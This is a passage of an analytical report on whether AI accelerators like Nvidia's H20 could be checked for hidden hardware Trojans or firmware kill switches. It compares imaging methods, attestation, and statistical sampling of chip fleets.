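| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
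| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms. It found every added cell, which is encouraging because a Trojan usually needs some extra logic. The three changes it missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, which is the newest of the four but still several generations older than an H20.

False alarms were not a serious problem on chips this small. Debris or dust affected 161 cells, and a cleaner laboratory would avoid many of these cases. False alarms would be a much bigger problem on an accelerator. The 28 nm chip produced 360, about one for every 4,100 cells. At that rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 245,000, and someone would have to look at all of them.

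Imaging time also grows. The 28 nm chip took about 36 hours for slightly less than a square millimetre. At that rate, one microscope would need about 3.4 years to image the 800 square millimetres of an H100, even without the sharper images that smaller cells require. That is longer than the 310 days estimated for an LLSI scan, but it is easier to shorten. A dismantled chip no longer has to run, so the laboratory could cut it up and share the pieces among many microscopes, though it would lose a little circuitry along the cuts.

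Puschner and colleagues assumed an honest designer, treating only the factory and transport as hostile and describing the other steps as free of Trojans. Their detection rates therefore apply only to the bottom two rows of the earlier table on who added the function. The blue team examined only the layer with the cells, so it would have missed a change confined to the wiring above. LLSI might miss such a change too.

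### A second look at the same images

The team published its images, and a group that included some of the same researchers reanalysed them in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, March 2026). The group wanted to know whether the misses at 28 nm were due to poor images or to the cells themselves. They looked at the contacts between transistors and wiring, which appear as bright dots. They averaged up to 50 examples of each cell type to find its true pattern of dots, then checked whether any cell fitted another type's pattern better than its own.

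When they repeated the search for the 24 replaced cells, the new method found all of them:

| Chip | Replaced cells found, 2023 | False alarms, 2023 | Replaced cells found, 2026 | False alarms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The jump at 65 nm came from bright flaws in the images that the software mistook for contacts. The older method is less affected by such flaws, and Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both. For the 28 nm chip, the analysis took only about a day on an ordinary laptop and two to four hours of an analyst's time.

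Finding all six changes at 28 nm is a clear improvement, but a method that caught only 61% of such changes would have a 5% chance of doing the same. The red team also picked its changes more or less at random, whereas an adversary who knew about the inspection would choose them deliberately.

The other finding, that some cell types with different functions look alike, is more worrying for anyone who hopes to inspect an accelerator this way. Dorschel and colleagues scored the similarity of each pair of cell types that had the same width but different functions, with 1 meaning that the patterns of dots were identical. The average was between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three older chips and 0.50 on the 28 nm chip. Five pairs at 28 nm scored 1, and the method often failed to tell those cells apart. Since averaging had already removed most of the noise, sharper images of the same layer would not help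 much. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to grow as cells shrink, but they had only one 28 nm chip, so the evidence for a trend is thin. They recommend that designers of high-security chips avoid cell types that look alike and that manufacturers make every type visibly different, though neither measure helps with existing chips.

The public version of the design files, described in *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, covers only the area with the standard cells and reduces the cells to outlines. Dorschel and colleagues still found every replaced cell with it in their re-analysis. A prover could perhaps protect its trade secrets by letting a verifier check the foundry's work with such a file, which gives away only where each type of cell belongs. The verifier could not work out from the file what the chip does, though, so it could not replace a design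 review.

### Two methods that leave the circuit in place

X-ray ptychography and infrared photography can both image a chip without stripping its layers. Neither needs the chip to be running, and they have almost opposite strengths:

| | X-ray ptychography | Infrared inspection (IRIS) |
|---|---|---|
| What it shows | wiring in three dimensions, and transistors at the finest resolution | memory blocks, other large blocks and the texture of the logic |
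| Resolution | 4 nm on a cut-out sample, about 19 nm on a flat chip | about 1 µm |
| Area in published images | less than 5 µm across at 4 nm, 40 µm across at 19 nm | whole dies several millimetres wide |
| Equipment | a synchrotron, an X-ray source the size of a building | a modified digital camera and infrared lamps |
| State of the chip | out of its package and often thinned | still on its circuit board, with the back exposed |

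### X-ray ptychography

A synchrotron accelerates electrons to nearly the speed of light and bends their path with magnets, which makes them emit intense X-rays. In ptychography, researchers direct a narrow X-ray beam at one small spot on the chip after another. The metal and silicon at each spot scatter the X-rays, and a detector records the resulting pattern. The spots overlap, so each part of the chip contributes to several patterns, and a computer can work out the structure that best fits all of them. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

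*The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) describes how their team developed the method at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. They began with a cylinder 10 µm wide, cut from a 22 nm Intel processor, and published images of its copper wiring in 2017. Cutting out a sample destroys the chip, so they built an instrument that holds a flat chip at an angle to the beam and rotates it. By late 2018 they had used it on a 16 nm chip.

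As a test, the researchers put a small flaw into the design file for the lowest wiring layer and compared the file with the X-ray image. The mismatch was "immediately obvious". The Bochum team used the same method, but this test had only a single flaw, whose location the researchers knew. It shows that the images are good enough for the task, but not how often an examiner would succeed without being told where to look.

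X-rays appeal to a verifier mainly because they can show rewired gates, which LLSI could easily miss. X-rays also pass through thin layers of metal, so backside power wiring should not block them.

Speed is the main obstacle. In the team's early experiments, a scan of a square 0.3 mm on a side took 30 hours at a resolution of 500 nm, which is too coarse to follow individual wires in the lower layers. A 19 nm scan of an area only 40 µm wide took 60 hours. If that area was square, about 500,000 of them would fit on an H100, and scanning them all at the same rate would take more than 3,000 years. Levi and Aeppli hope that better X-ray sources and optics will one day deliver 10,000 times as many X-rays. If scanning speed rose in proportion, scanning an H100 would take about four months.

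Resolution has improved faster than coverage. In 2024 the team reached 4 nm by taking many short exposures at each spot, which let its software correct for tiny movements of the beam. According to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, the sample, which the researchers had cut from a commercial chip with an ion beam, was less than 5 µm across. Fattaruso reported in *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* that collecting the data took 40 hours, though brighter sources could in theory reduce that to one.

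The researchers have publicly predicted more than they have demonstrated. In 2022 Levi and Aeppli expected improvements over the next few years to make it possible to map entire chips within hours. In USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024), Levi said that after a few upgrades there would be "no real barrier" to offering non-destructive reverse engineering as a service. But in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025), Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, including Levi and Aeppli, concede that such methods lack the throughput for large-scale microchip inspection. They propose to save time by exploiting chips' flat, layered structure. No one seems to have published a map of a whole advanced processor that shows its finest wiring.

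The word "non-destructive" also needs qualification, because the X-rays in these experiments penetrate only about 30 µm, far less than the thickness of a standard die. The verifier would have to remove an accelerator's die from its package and probably thin it, and the accelerator might never work again.

The newest results make progress on particular problems. *BeST* (2026), from November, presents a new way of computing the three-dimensional image. The researchers tried it at a synchrotron in Hamburg on part of a commercial microcontroller that had been thinned from the back. The image is made of cubes 8.8 nm on a side, but the chip is a 40 nm design. MoveTheNeedle.news' *How do you map a microchip in real time?* (2026) describes an experiment at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, in which an AI agent used live X-ray images to decide where to scan next and located the boundary between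 two regions of a chip. Such steering saves time when researchers know what they are looking for, but a verifier searching for an unknown circuit still has to cover the whole die.

Other researchers are trying to do without a synchrotron. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes a laboratory X-ray instrument that imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip, equivalent to a cube 11 µm on a side, in just over 10 hours. The same instrument had needed about 240 hours with its previous detector, and the researchers estimate that two hours with the new one would have been enough for similar quality. They do not expect laboratory instruments ever to match a synchrotron's speed or resolution. A laboratory instrument would still have advantages for verification, because a government could keep it in its own building and would not have to send the chip to one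 of a handful of foreign facilities.

### Infrared inspection

Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer known as "bunnie", instead asks what ordinary users could check for themselves. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) removes the filter that blocks infrared light from a digital camera, shines infrared lamps at the back of a chip, and photographs the light that returns from the lowest metal layers. The chip can stay on its circuit board. In a blog post of almost the same name, *Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang uses a camera that costs about $180 and notes that laboratory equipment for imaging chips through the back costs six or seven figures.

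The images resolve details of about a micrometre, which is too coarse to show individual logic gates but fine enough to show where the memory blocks, input and output circuits and areas of logic are. According to Huang, IRIS can determine the size of a memory block to within a few rows or columns, even on chips made with processes below 10 nm. The method cannot confirm that a chip has no extra circuitry, but it puts an upper limit on how much there could be.

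That limit is informative for large Trojans but not for small ones. One pixel of Huang's sharpest published image covers the area of about 130 transistors on an H100. A hidden memory of one kilobyte needs about 49,000 transistors, which would cover nearly 400 pixels at the chip's average density. The thousand-transistor circuit that recognises a 128-bit trigger would cover about eight pixels and might slightly change the image's texture. A six-gate Trojan would fit within a single pixel and not be visible.

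To detect small Trojans, Huang proposes combining the photograph with a self-test, built into the chip, that checks logic too small for the camera to resolve. A Trojan could try to defeat the test by supplying the right answers, but it would need extra circuitry to do so, and a well-designed test can make that circuitry large enough to photograph. He estimates that this is achievable on a 28 nm chip, and expects smaller processes to need more elaborate tests. The designer has to build in the test, however, and a verifier who distrusts the designer would have to review it.

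All these methods have trouble detecting changes to a transistor's dopants. Huang says that such changes would be invisible to electron microscopes and X-ray ptychography as well as to IRIS. That is slightly too pessimistic about electron microscopes, since Dorschel and colleagues mention special techniques that can reveal dopants, though they cost too much to be practical over an entire die. Dopant changes are the one kind that laser imaging might detect better than the other methods, if it works on real silicon as Krachenfels and colleagues hope.

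IRIS is much faster than laser imaging. With a 10-megapixel camera and pixels as fine as Huang's best, covering an H100 would take about 65 photographs, plus some extra for overlap, with an exposure of a few seconds each. The inspector would have to remove the cooler first, and the metal on a chip with backside power would block the light IRIS uses as well as the laser.

Huang also reports refining the method since 2023. In *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, he admits that he had picked each sharp picture in the original paper from dozens of fuzzy ones, which made the method "shaky as a foundation for full-chip verification". In a later blog post, *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust*, he applies it to the Baochip-1x, a chip whose source description is public. Anyone can count the memory blocks in the photograph and compare the number with the source.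 Huang argues that this rules out extra memory blocks, because even the smallest are far larger than the finest detail the image can show.

The Baochip-1x avoids the problem of a dishonest designer as far as any chip can, because anyone can read its reference design. Huang says that IRIS works best with open designs, because with a closed one "we don't know what we're looking at". Nvidia is unlikely to publish the design of an accelerator, but it could publish the number, size and position of the memory blocks on the H20. That would reveal far less than the design files, and a regulator could check it with an infrared camera in an afternoon.

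## What firmware, fuses and later updates leave open

An infrared photograph can confirm how many memory blocks an H20 has, but it doesn't show what they contain. Some of them hold firmware, which controls much of what the chip does. A kill switch written in firmware needs no extra circuits, so an image of the chip's circuits would still match the design files.

### The controllers and their firmware

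Nvidia publishes little about the controllers inside its graphics processing units (GPUs), as it calls its accelerators. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the H100's arrangement by intercepting the messages that Nvidia's software sends to the chip and comparing them with Nvidia's patents. They were studying confidential computing, a mode that encrypts customers' data so that the company running the server cannot read it. Three small processors on the die matter most:

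- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts as soon as the chip has power, and checks firmware before other controllers run it.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) initialises the chip and manages its resources.
- A security processor called SEC2 handles encrypted data and, according to the patents, produces signed reports on the chip's condition.

The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how a Hopper or Blackwell GPU starts. The FSP first runs code from a boot ROM, whose contents are permanent. The driver, the software that operates the GPU from the server, then gives the FSP the location of a first piece of firmware. The FSP checks that firmware's signature and starts it. The firmware then checks and loads the GSP's main firmware. Gu and colleagues report that Nvidia signs both pieces and usually ships them with its driver. A driver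 update can therefore change how the chip behaves the next time it starts.

The signature check stops a middleman from installing altered firmware, but Nvidia can sign any firmware it likes. The check also stops the chip's owner from replacing Nvidia's firmware with a version the owner has written or reviewed.

Outsiders struggle even to establish which controller does what. In the Linux documentation, SEC2 has no part in starting a Hopper or Blackwell GPU. A reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller* places SEC2 last in the H100's start-up chain, while Gu and colleagues found signs that it can start the GSP on Blackwell. These accounts may describe different stages or versions. Gu and colleagues say that how the controllers divide the work makes no difference to security as long as the customer trusts all of them. A verifier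 who trusts none of them needs a full list of what runs on each controller, which Nvidia has not published.

### Fuses and stored settings

A fuse on a chip is an element that the manufacturer can permanently alter to record one bit. Manufacturers typically use fuses to turn off defective units. Nvidia also uses them to give each H100 a unique identity key, which only SEC2 can read.

Software can change other settings after the sale without updating the firmware. The Linux documentation calls these settings "knobs", and they control functions such as error correction, confidential computing and the links between GPUs. Each knob has an active value, which applies until the next restart, and a stored value, which takes effect at later starts.

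| What determines the behaviour | Where it is | When it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits and boot ROM | on the die | never |
| Fuses | on the die | once per fuse |
| Stored settings | in a memory attached to the GPU | at any time, with effect from a later start |
| Firmware in flash memory | on the GPU's board | when someone installs an update |
| Firmware supplied by the driver | on the server, then in the GPU | at any start, if the driver has changed |

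A circuit image can cover the item in the table's first row, and perhaps the second if the verifier knows what each fuse means. It doesn't capture the items in the other three rows, which Nvidia or the server's operator can change after the inspection.

### A kill switch with no extra transistors

Suppose the GSP's firmware compared incoming messages with a secret 128-bit value and refused further work when one matched. A dedicated circuit for this comparison would need about a thousand transistors, which a laser might detect. The firmware version needs no new transistors, because the GSP can already compare any two numbers. It adds only the 16-byte secret value and a few instructions.

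The H100 already cannot run without validly signed firmware, a documented security feature enforced by the FSP. Similar checks could enforce a licence. In 2025 Representative Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to prevent exported chips from booting unless they were properly licensed, and that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products. The Chip Security Act does not require chips to block booting in this way, but Foster has said that he will propose operating licences for advanced GPUs next year. If Nvidia announced that its firmware would enforce those licences, the chip would have a publicly disclosed kill switch.

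Firmware puts a limit on what even a perfect microscope can achieve. Let *s* be the share of the verifier's initial suspicion that concerns circuits, with the rest concerning firmware. If imaging detects a fraction *d* of hidden circuits, the probability of a hidden function after a clean result is

*p*(1 − *sd*) / (1 − *psd*)

where *p* is the initial suspicion. With *p* at 10%, *d* at 90% and all of the suspicion on circuits, the result is the 1.1% calculated earlier. If half of the suspicion concerns firmware, it is 5.8%, and a microscope that never missed a circuit would improve that only to 5.3%. A prover who expects an inspection has a good reason to use firmware, so a verifier should probably set *s* well below one half.

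### Location checks that arrive as software

Ping-based location checks estimate a chip's distance from how quickly it responds to a server. Supporters of the Chip Security Act say these checks need only a software update. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 0.8 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most about 80 kilometres (50 miles) away. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts the method's accuracy at roughly 50 miles and says working prototypes exist on H100s. It proposes building on the attestation functions already in modern GPUs.

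The Action Fund also says that this software could not slow a chip down or switch it off. That may well be true of the software it proposes, but nothing in the transistors prevents a different update from making the chip stop working whenever it fails the location check. A verifier would have to read the update to know whether it did this.

Nvidia's tracking software shows how quickly a chip's functions can change after it is made. In December 2025 Nvidia introduced what it now calls Fleet Intelligence as an optional service for monitoring GPUs in data centres, and repeated that its GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. On November 30, 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neocloud" providers, newer cloud companies that rent out its GPUs, outside the United States. It said that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs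 and that customers could use it to verify the identity and location of their products for export audits. An H100 installed in 2024 might now have to report its location, although its transistors have not changed since it left the factory.

Fleet Intelligence is a disclosed function. Its main component is a program on the server that sends measurements such as power use, temperature and errors to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia says the program only reads data and does not change the server's configuration, and it publishes the source code so that customers can check this. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service estimates location from server data and communication delays. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* noted when the service launched that Nvidia could not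 use it to switch off GPUs found to have been smuggled to China.

None of this shows what the GPU's firmware can do. Firmware falls between the two categories in Nvidia's blog post, user-controlled software and hardwired switches, because Nvidia can update it but the owner can replace it only with firmware that Nvidia has signed. The post's flat denial of kill switches covers firmware too, but images of the chip cannot show whether that part of the denial is true.

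### What Nvidia and its industry association have said

Foster's claim that Nvidia privately agreed that the tracking requirements were feasible rests only on conversations. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives "never put anything in writing" but reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), a summary of the magazine's report.

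The magazine thought the private admission went further than anything Nvidia had said in public. That may overstate the contrast, since the Action Fund quotes Nvidia as having already called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". In October 2026 the magazine asked Nvidia whether Fleet Intelligence could help prevent smuggling, and Nvidia declined to answer directly. The next month, Nvidia made the software compulsory for some customers to help prevent smuggling.

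Foster's account is partly compatible with the Semiconductor Industry Association's public doubts about feasibility. According to the Action Fund, trade associations want the technology validated at global scale before the law applies. Nvidia could be able to build a tool that nobody has tested on millions of chips in many countries.

### What a record of stored values would add

Unlike X-rays and electron microscopes, LLSI can register stored values as well as circuits. In the FPGA experiments, the image showed whether a flip-flop held a 1 or a 0. On an accelerator, a similar snapshot might show which settings were active when the clock stopped, and whether the firmware in a controller's own memory differed from a reference version.

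Reading the firmware bit by bit would be much harder. The smallest square the best infrared lens can resolve contains about six transistors at the H100's average density, and a typical on-chip memory cell has six. Memory is denser than average, so several bits would blur together. The GSP's main firmware may be impossible to read with the laser. Gu and colleagues report that the chip copies it into the GPU's device memory. On an H100, that presumably means the memory stacks beside the processor, where metal blocks the laser.

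Some values in an untampered chip also change each time it starts. In confidential-computing mode, the H100 and the server negotiate a new secret and derive keys from it, of which Gu and colleagues list 44. Snapshots from two different starts would differ wherever the chip stores these keys, and the verifier would need to know which differences to ignore.

The snapshot also records only a single moment. A restart can load different firmware from the driver and apply new settings. The verifier would have to halt the chip for the scan and then restart it, so the snapshot would be out of date before the chip went back to work. The image of the circuits would still be valid, because a restart does not change them.

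### Security features that obstruct inspection

For an LLSI inspection, the verifier must be able to stop the chip in a known state and hold it there. Accelerators have features designed to prevent outsiders from controlling or observing the chip this way, because the same access would help an attacker steal data or keys.

Gu and colleagues measured the effect of one such feature, confidential computing, on an H100. A server normally controls the chip through a 16-megabyte range of addresses for its settings and status values. The researchers read the whole range four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, with the mode off and then on. With it off, 7.94% of the reads returned a nonzero value and 80.25% returned an error. With it on, 99.78% returned zero and only 1,042 returned a nonzero value. Nvidia has not published what those 1,042 locations are for, and the researchers asked it to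 explain them. A verifier could leave this mode off, but the chip would still check its firmware, and its debug connections would probably stay locked.

Failure analysts have a similar problem with chips from their own companies. At a November 2025 meeting reported by Electronic Device Failure Analysis, engineers discussed how to disable security firmware during diagnosis without compromising the rest of the system. They debated controlled ways to override the protections, and closer cooperation between security teams and the people who design test features. The magazine reported no agreed solution.

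An override also makes the verifier ask again whether the chip has hidden functions, because a secret override would itself be a backdoor. Even if the prover discloses the override and operates it during the inspection, the verifier still has to trust that the chip is in its normal state and not one set up for the inspection.

Identity keys make the conflict worse. An inspection that could read stored values in enough detail might also read the key that identifies the chip, and anyone with that key could impersonate it. Nvidia would have good reason to refuse such an inspection even if it had nothing to hide. According to Gu and colleagues, its confidential-computing design assumes that attackers will not open the package and probe the chip. They also exclude such attacks from their own analysis. They say the attacks are difficult and likely to damage the silicon, though a state laboratory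 with several spare chips might accept that risk.

### Attestation and its circularity

The usual way to check firmware is attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running. It relies on a hash, a short number calculated from a file. Even a tiny change to the file gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. On an H100 the process works roughly as follows:

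1. As the chip starts, it calculates hashes of its firmware and settings. It combines some of these with its fused secret to produce an attestation key.
2. The verifier's software sends a fresh random number and asks for a report. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old one.
3. The chip returns up to 64 measurements, signed with its attestation key.
4. The software checks a chain of certificates that links this key to Nvidia.
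5. It downloads the expected values, also signed by Nvidia, and compares them with the report.

Attestation solves the problem of expiry because a verifier can repeat it after every restart. Fleet Intelligence runs these checks daily or on demand, but its attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, so it would not help with an H20. Nvidia's own service also determines whether a GPU has passed.

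Attestation can still succeed with a modified driver, as a user on Nvidia's developer forum found after loading one. The reply, in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, explained that the measurements cover the fuses, the firmware in flash memory and the firmware that the driver loads, but not the driver itself, which the server has to attest to separately. More generally, Harack and colleagues say in the title of an appendix that reliable digital verification typically requires looking at the whole stack.

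A matching hash only shows that the firmware is the version Nvidia released. If Nvidia put a kill switch in that version, every chip would pass the check. Reviewers would have to read the firmware to rule this out, but Nvidia keeps most of it closed. Gloria Z (2026) also argues, in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, that once a vendor has patched a vulnerability, verifiers should immediately treat chips on the old version as insecure. Each security update would therefore need a new review.

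Even a full review would leave a circular argument if the verifier distrusts the designer:

| What attestation relies on | Who provides it |
|---|---|
| Identity key in the fuses | Nvidia |
| Certificates that vouch for the key | Nvidia |
| Expected values for the firmware | Nvidia |
| Boot ROM and circuits that measure the firmware | Nvidia's design, made by TSMC |

Attestation assumes that the hardware's reports are accurate, which is part of what the verifier wants to establish. A chip could run one version of the firmware and report the hash of another. Gloria Z also points out that anyone who has a chip's attestation key, or can certify a new one, could in principle produce valid reports without having the chip. She considers the origin of these keys the hardest part of such systems to accept.

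These objections matter much less to a cloud customer who trusts Nvidia but not the company that runs the server. Attestation is designed for that customer. China's regulator, however, suspects Nvidia itself, the company at the root of the system.

Imaging could partly resolve the circularity. The circuits that check and measure firmware occupy only a fraction of the die, so a verifier could concentrate on them. If, for illustration, they covered one square millimetre, a scan with the settings used for the 310-day estimate would take about nine hours. The verifier would still need a trustworthy design to compare them with and a laser method that works on a 4 nm chip. The verifier would also have to rule out circuits elsewhere on the die that could feed false data to the ones already checked.

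Gloria Z sees some hope in open designs for security hardware, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which anyone can inspect. She also mentions physically unclonable functions, circuits that derive a chip's identity from random variation in manufacturing, so the vendor does not have to install a key. Such measures could make attestation on future accelerators easier to trust, but nobody can add them to an H20's silicon.

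## From the examined chips to the whole fleet

Suppose a laboratory has examined one H20 and found no undeclared circuits. The data centre it came from may hold 100,000 more. The laboratory can't examine them all, and if it used an electron microscope, it destroyed the chip it examined. Any certificate covering the rest of the fleet therefore relies on inference from a sample.

### When a sample represents the fleet

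The verifier has to pick the sample at random from a complete list of the chips. A prover who selects the sample, or learns of it early enough, can keep altered chips out of it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests that inspectors name randomly chosen chips by their unique identifiers and that the operator then give access to them. Inspections would often come at short notice and at random times.

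China's regulator has an advantage because the H20s it worries about are in China, so it can choose which ones to examine without Nvidia's involvement. But someone in the supply chain could have sent altered chips only to certain customers. A few hundred H20s bought on the open market would reveal little about those delivered to a ministry, so the regulator would have to sample the ministry's chips separately.

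Nobody may substitute chips after the draw, either. The laboratory must receive the chip the verifier picked, and the chips left behind must stay unchanged.

The verifier also needs to know how likely the examination is to expose an altered chip. Nobody has measured this for laser imaging of a 4 nm accelerator.

### How many chips to examine

Let *N* be the number of chips in the fleet, *K* the number of altered ones and *n* the number examined. The chance that a particular altered chip escapes the sample is 1 − *n*/*N*, and the chance that all *K* escape is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*K*. If the verifier wants a probability *c* of examining at least one altered chip, the required sample is

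*n* ≈ *N*(1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*K*))

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses a formula of this kind to plan its measurements. The formula is slightly approximate because inspectors do not put an item back before drawing the next. Two of the agency's statisticians, Krieger and Burr, found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that an exact calculation saves at most three samples in the cases that matter for nuclear inspections.

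For a fleet of 100,000 chips and a confidence of 95%, the results are:

| Altered chips in the fleet | Examinations needed if none fails | Examinations needed if half fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 300 | about 600 |
| 100 | about 2,950 | about 5,900 |
| 10 | about 25,900 | about 51,800 |
| 1 | 95,000 | impossible |

The last entry is impossible because even examining all 100,000 chips would give only a 50% chance of detecting the altered one.

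A clean sample of 300 chips is good evidence that the fleet contains fewer than 1,000 altered chips, but it is almost no evidence against there being ten. If ten chips were altered, a sample of that size would include at least one of them only 3% of the time. A verifier who initially saw a 10% chance that someone had altered ten chips should lower that only to 9.7%.

In the right-hand column, each examination of an altered chip has a one-in-two chance of exposing the change, so the verifier needs twice as many examinations. Huber (2026) makes the same point about searching satellites for nuclear warheads in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*. The chance of finding a warhead depends only on the product of the share of satellites inspected and the chance of recognising a warhead during an inspection. Inspecting a random tenth of 7,852 Starlink satellites would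 give a 37% chance of finding at least one of five hidden warheads. If inspections never missed a warhead, the chance would be 41%.

Doubling the sample helps only if the laboratory misses Trojans at random. Dust or a drifting focus might hide a Trojan in one chip and not in the next. But if the Trojan is too small for the lens to resolve, the laboratory will miss it in every altered chip. Most weaknesses of laser imaging, such as its limited resolution and its difficulty with rewired metal, cause this second kind of failure. A verifier who treats these failures as random will put too much trust in the results from a larger sample.

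Even 300 laser examinations would take 50 microscopes about five years, at the 310 days per chip estimated earlier. Destructive examination uses up the chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a price of $30,000 for an H100. At that price, the verifier would destroy $9 million worth of chips to look for 1,000 altered ones, and nearly $780 million worth to look for ten.

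Nuclear inspectors save effort by making quick measurements on many items and precise ones on a few. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training guide, gives an example with 200 items of nuclear material. Inspectors check six for whether the material is there at all, three for whether the amount is roughly right, and one very precisely. One precise measurement can be enough because a state that removes only a little material from each item has to tamper with many of them.

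An adversary who makes a Trojan smaller does not have to put it in more chips, because a six-gate Trojan may do as much harm as one with a thousand transistors. The verifier could therefore use infrared photographs to screen a whole fleet for large additions, but would still need just as many slow examinations to look for small ones.

### How many altered chips an adversary needs

The verifier doesn't know *K* and has to work out how many altered chips would be worth an adversary's trouble. The IAEA can use physics to answer the equivalent question for nuclear material. For low-enriched uranium, it looks for the loss of an amount containing 75 kg of uranium-235, roughly what a bomb might take. In Geist's example, a power plant has 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kg of uranium-235, so a state would have to empty 15 of them to get that much. Checking five at random gives a 50% chance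 of detecting the theft. For chips, the answer depends on what the adversary wants to do.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to catch an adversary training a large AI model in secret. Chips would occasionally log traces of what they were running, and inspectors would check a random sample for forbidden training or for tampering with the logs. A single incriminating chip would expose the whole training run, so inspectors could catch runs that use more chips with smaller samples. Shavit calculates that in a fleet of 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to examine about 60 a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run that about 4,000 H100s could complete in a year. For a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which ten H100s could complete in a year, they would need to examine about 24,300.

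The same statistics apply to hidden circuits, but inspecting each chip for them takes more work. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year by matching serial numbers, reading logs and looking for signs of physical tampering. These checks are a sensible way to catch an owner who attacks a chip after buying it, because most such attacks leave damage that is hard to conceal. A Trojan built in at the factory leaves no such damage, and Shavit says that fully addressing supply-chain attacks is beyond the paper's scope.

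Harack and colleagues accept Shavit's reasoning when cheating requires many altered chips, but not when an outsider is trying to break into a protected group of chips, because one altered chip may then be enough. Chips in such a group share sensitive data unencrypted, so an outsider who controlled one could read large amounts of it. In that case the last row of the table applies, and the verifier has to examine 95,000 of the 100,000 chips.

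The two positions are compatible, and which one applies depends on the hidden function. A kill switch disables only the accelerator that contains it, and operators are used to replacing chips that fail. To cripple a data centre for long, an adversary would probably need the switch in a large share of the chips, and a sample of a few hundred would very likely include at least one of them. But chips in a training run work in step, so one that stalls can hold up the others, and a chip that quietly corrupts results could do damage for some time before anyone traced it. A backdoor for stealing data is the harder case because one compromised chip may be enough. A sample of 300 could at best support a certificate that fewer than 1% of the chips contain a kill switch, but it could not support a certificate that no chip contains a backdoor.

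The Chinese regulator, by contrast, suspected the H20 as a product rather than a few stray chips. If Nvidia had built a kill switch into the common design, all 100,000 chips would have it, so a sample of one would include it. The regulator could concentrate on examining one chip very thoroughly, then repeat the examination on a few more in case the first went wrong. It would still lack a reference that Nvidia had not supplied.

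### Why nobody can prove two chips identical

Sampling would be unnecessary if the verifier could examine one chip thoroughly and then prove that all the others were identical to it. Harack and colleagues say there is no known way to prove this even for two chips.

Comparing hashes is enough to check that two software files are identical, but nobody can "hash" hardware, according to *IRIS*, a 2024 set of slides by Huang, who goes by bunnie. Even two Trojan-free chips from the same wafer differ slightly in the size, doping and leakage of their transistors. Anyone comparing chips has to decide how much difference to tolerate, and a Trojan that causes a smaller difference will pass.

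Better instruments allow a stricter comparison, but the most thorough ones destroy the chips. Infrared photographs miss small changes. In one of bunnie's examples, someone weakens a chip's encryption by changing only the wiring in its middle layers. The change adds no gates, and the photographs of the clean and altered chips look the same. He expects detecting such a change to take equipment costing more than $1 million or an entirely new technique.

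### Between the check and the use

Programmers call it a "time of check versus time of use" flaw when a program checks something and then uses it later, after someone has had a chance to change it. According to the same slides, hardware is "one big" problem of this kind. An accelerator may run for years after an inspection, and if the inspection was destructive, none of the chips in use have been examined.

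A swap could happen at many points. According to the slides, people trust couriers whose identity they have not checked, and anyone can buy a product, modify it and return it. Data centres also replace failed accelerators, and the replacements were not in the fleet when the verifier drew the sample. Harack and colleagues therefore recommend reinspecting hardware after maintenance, as well as at random and whenever the verifier asks.

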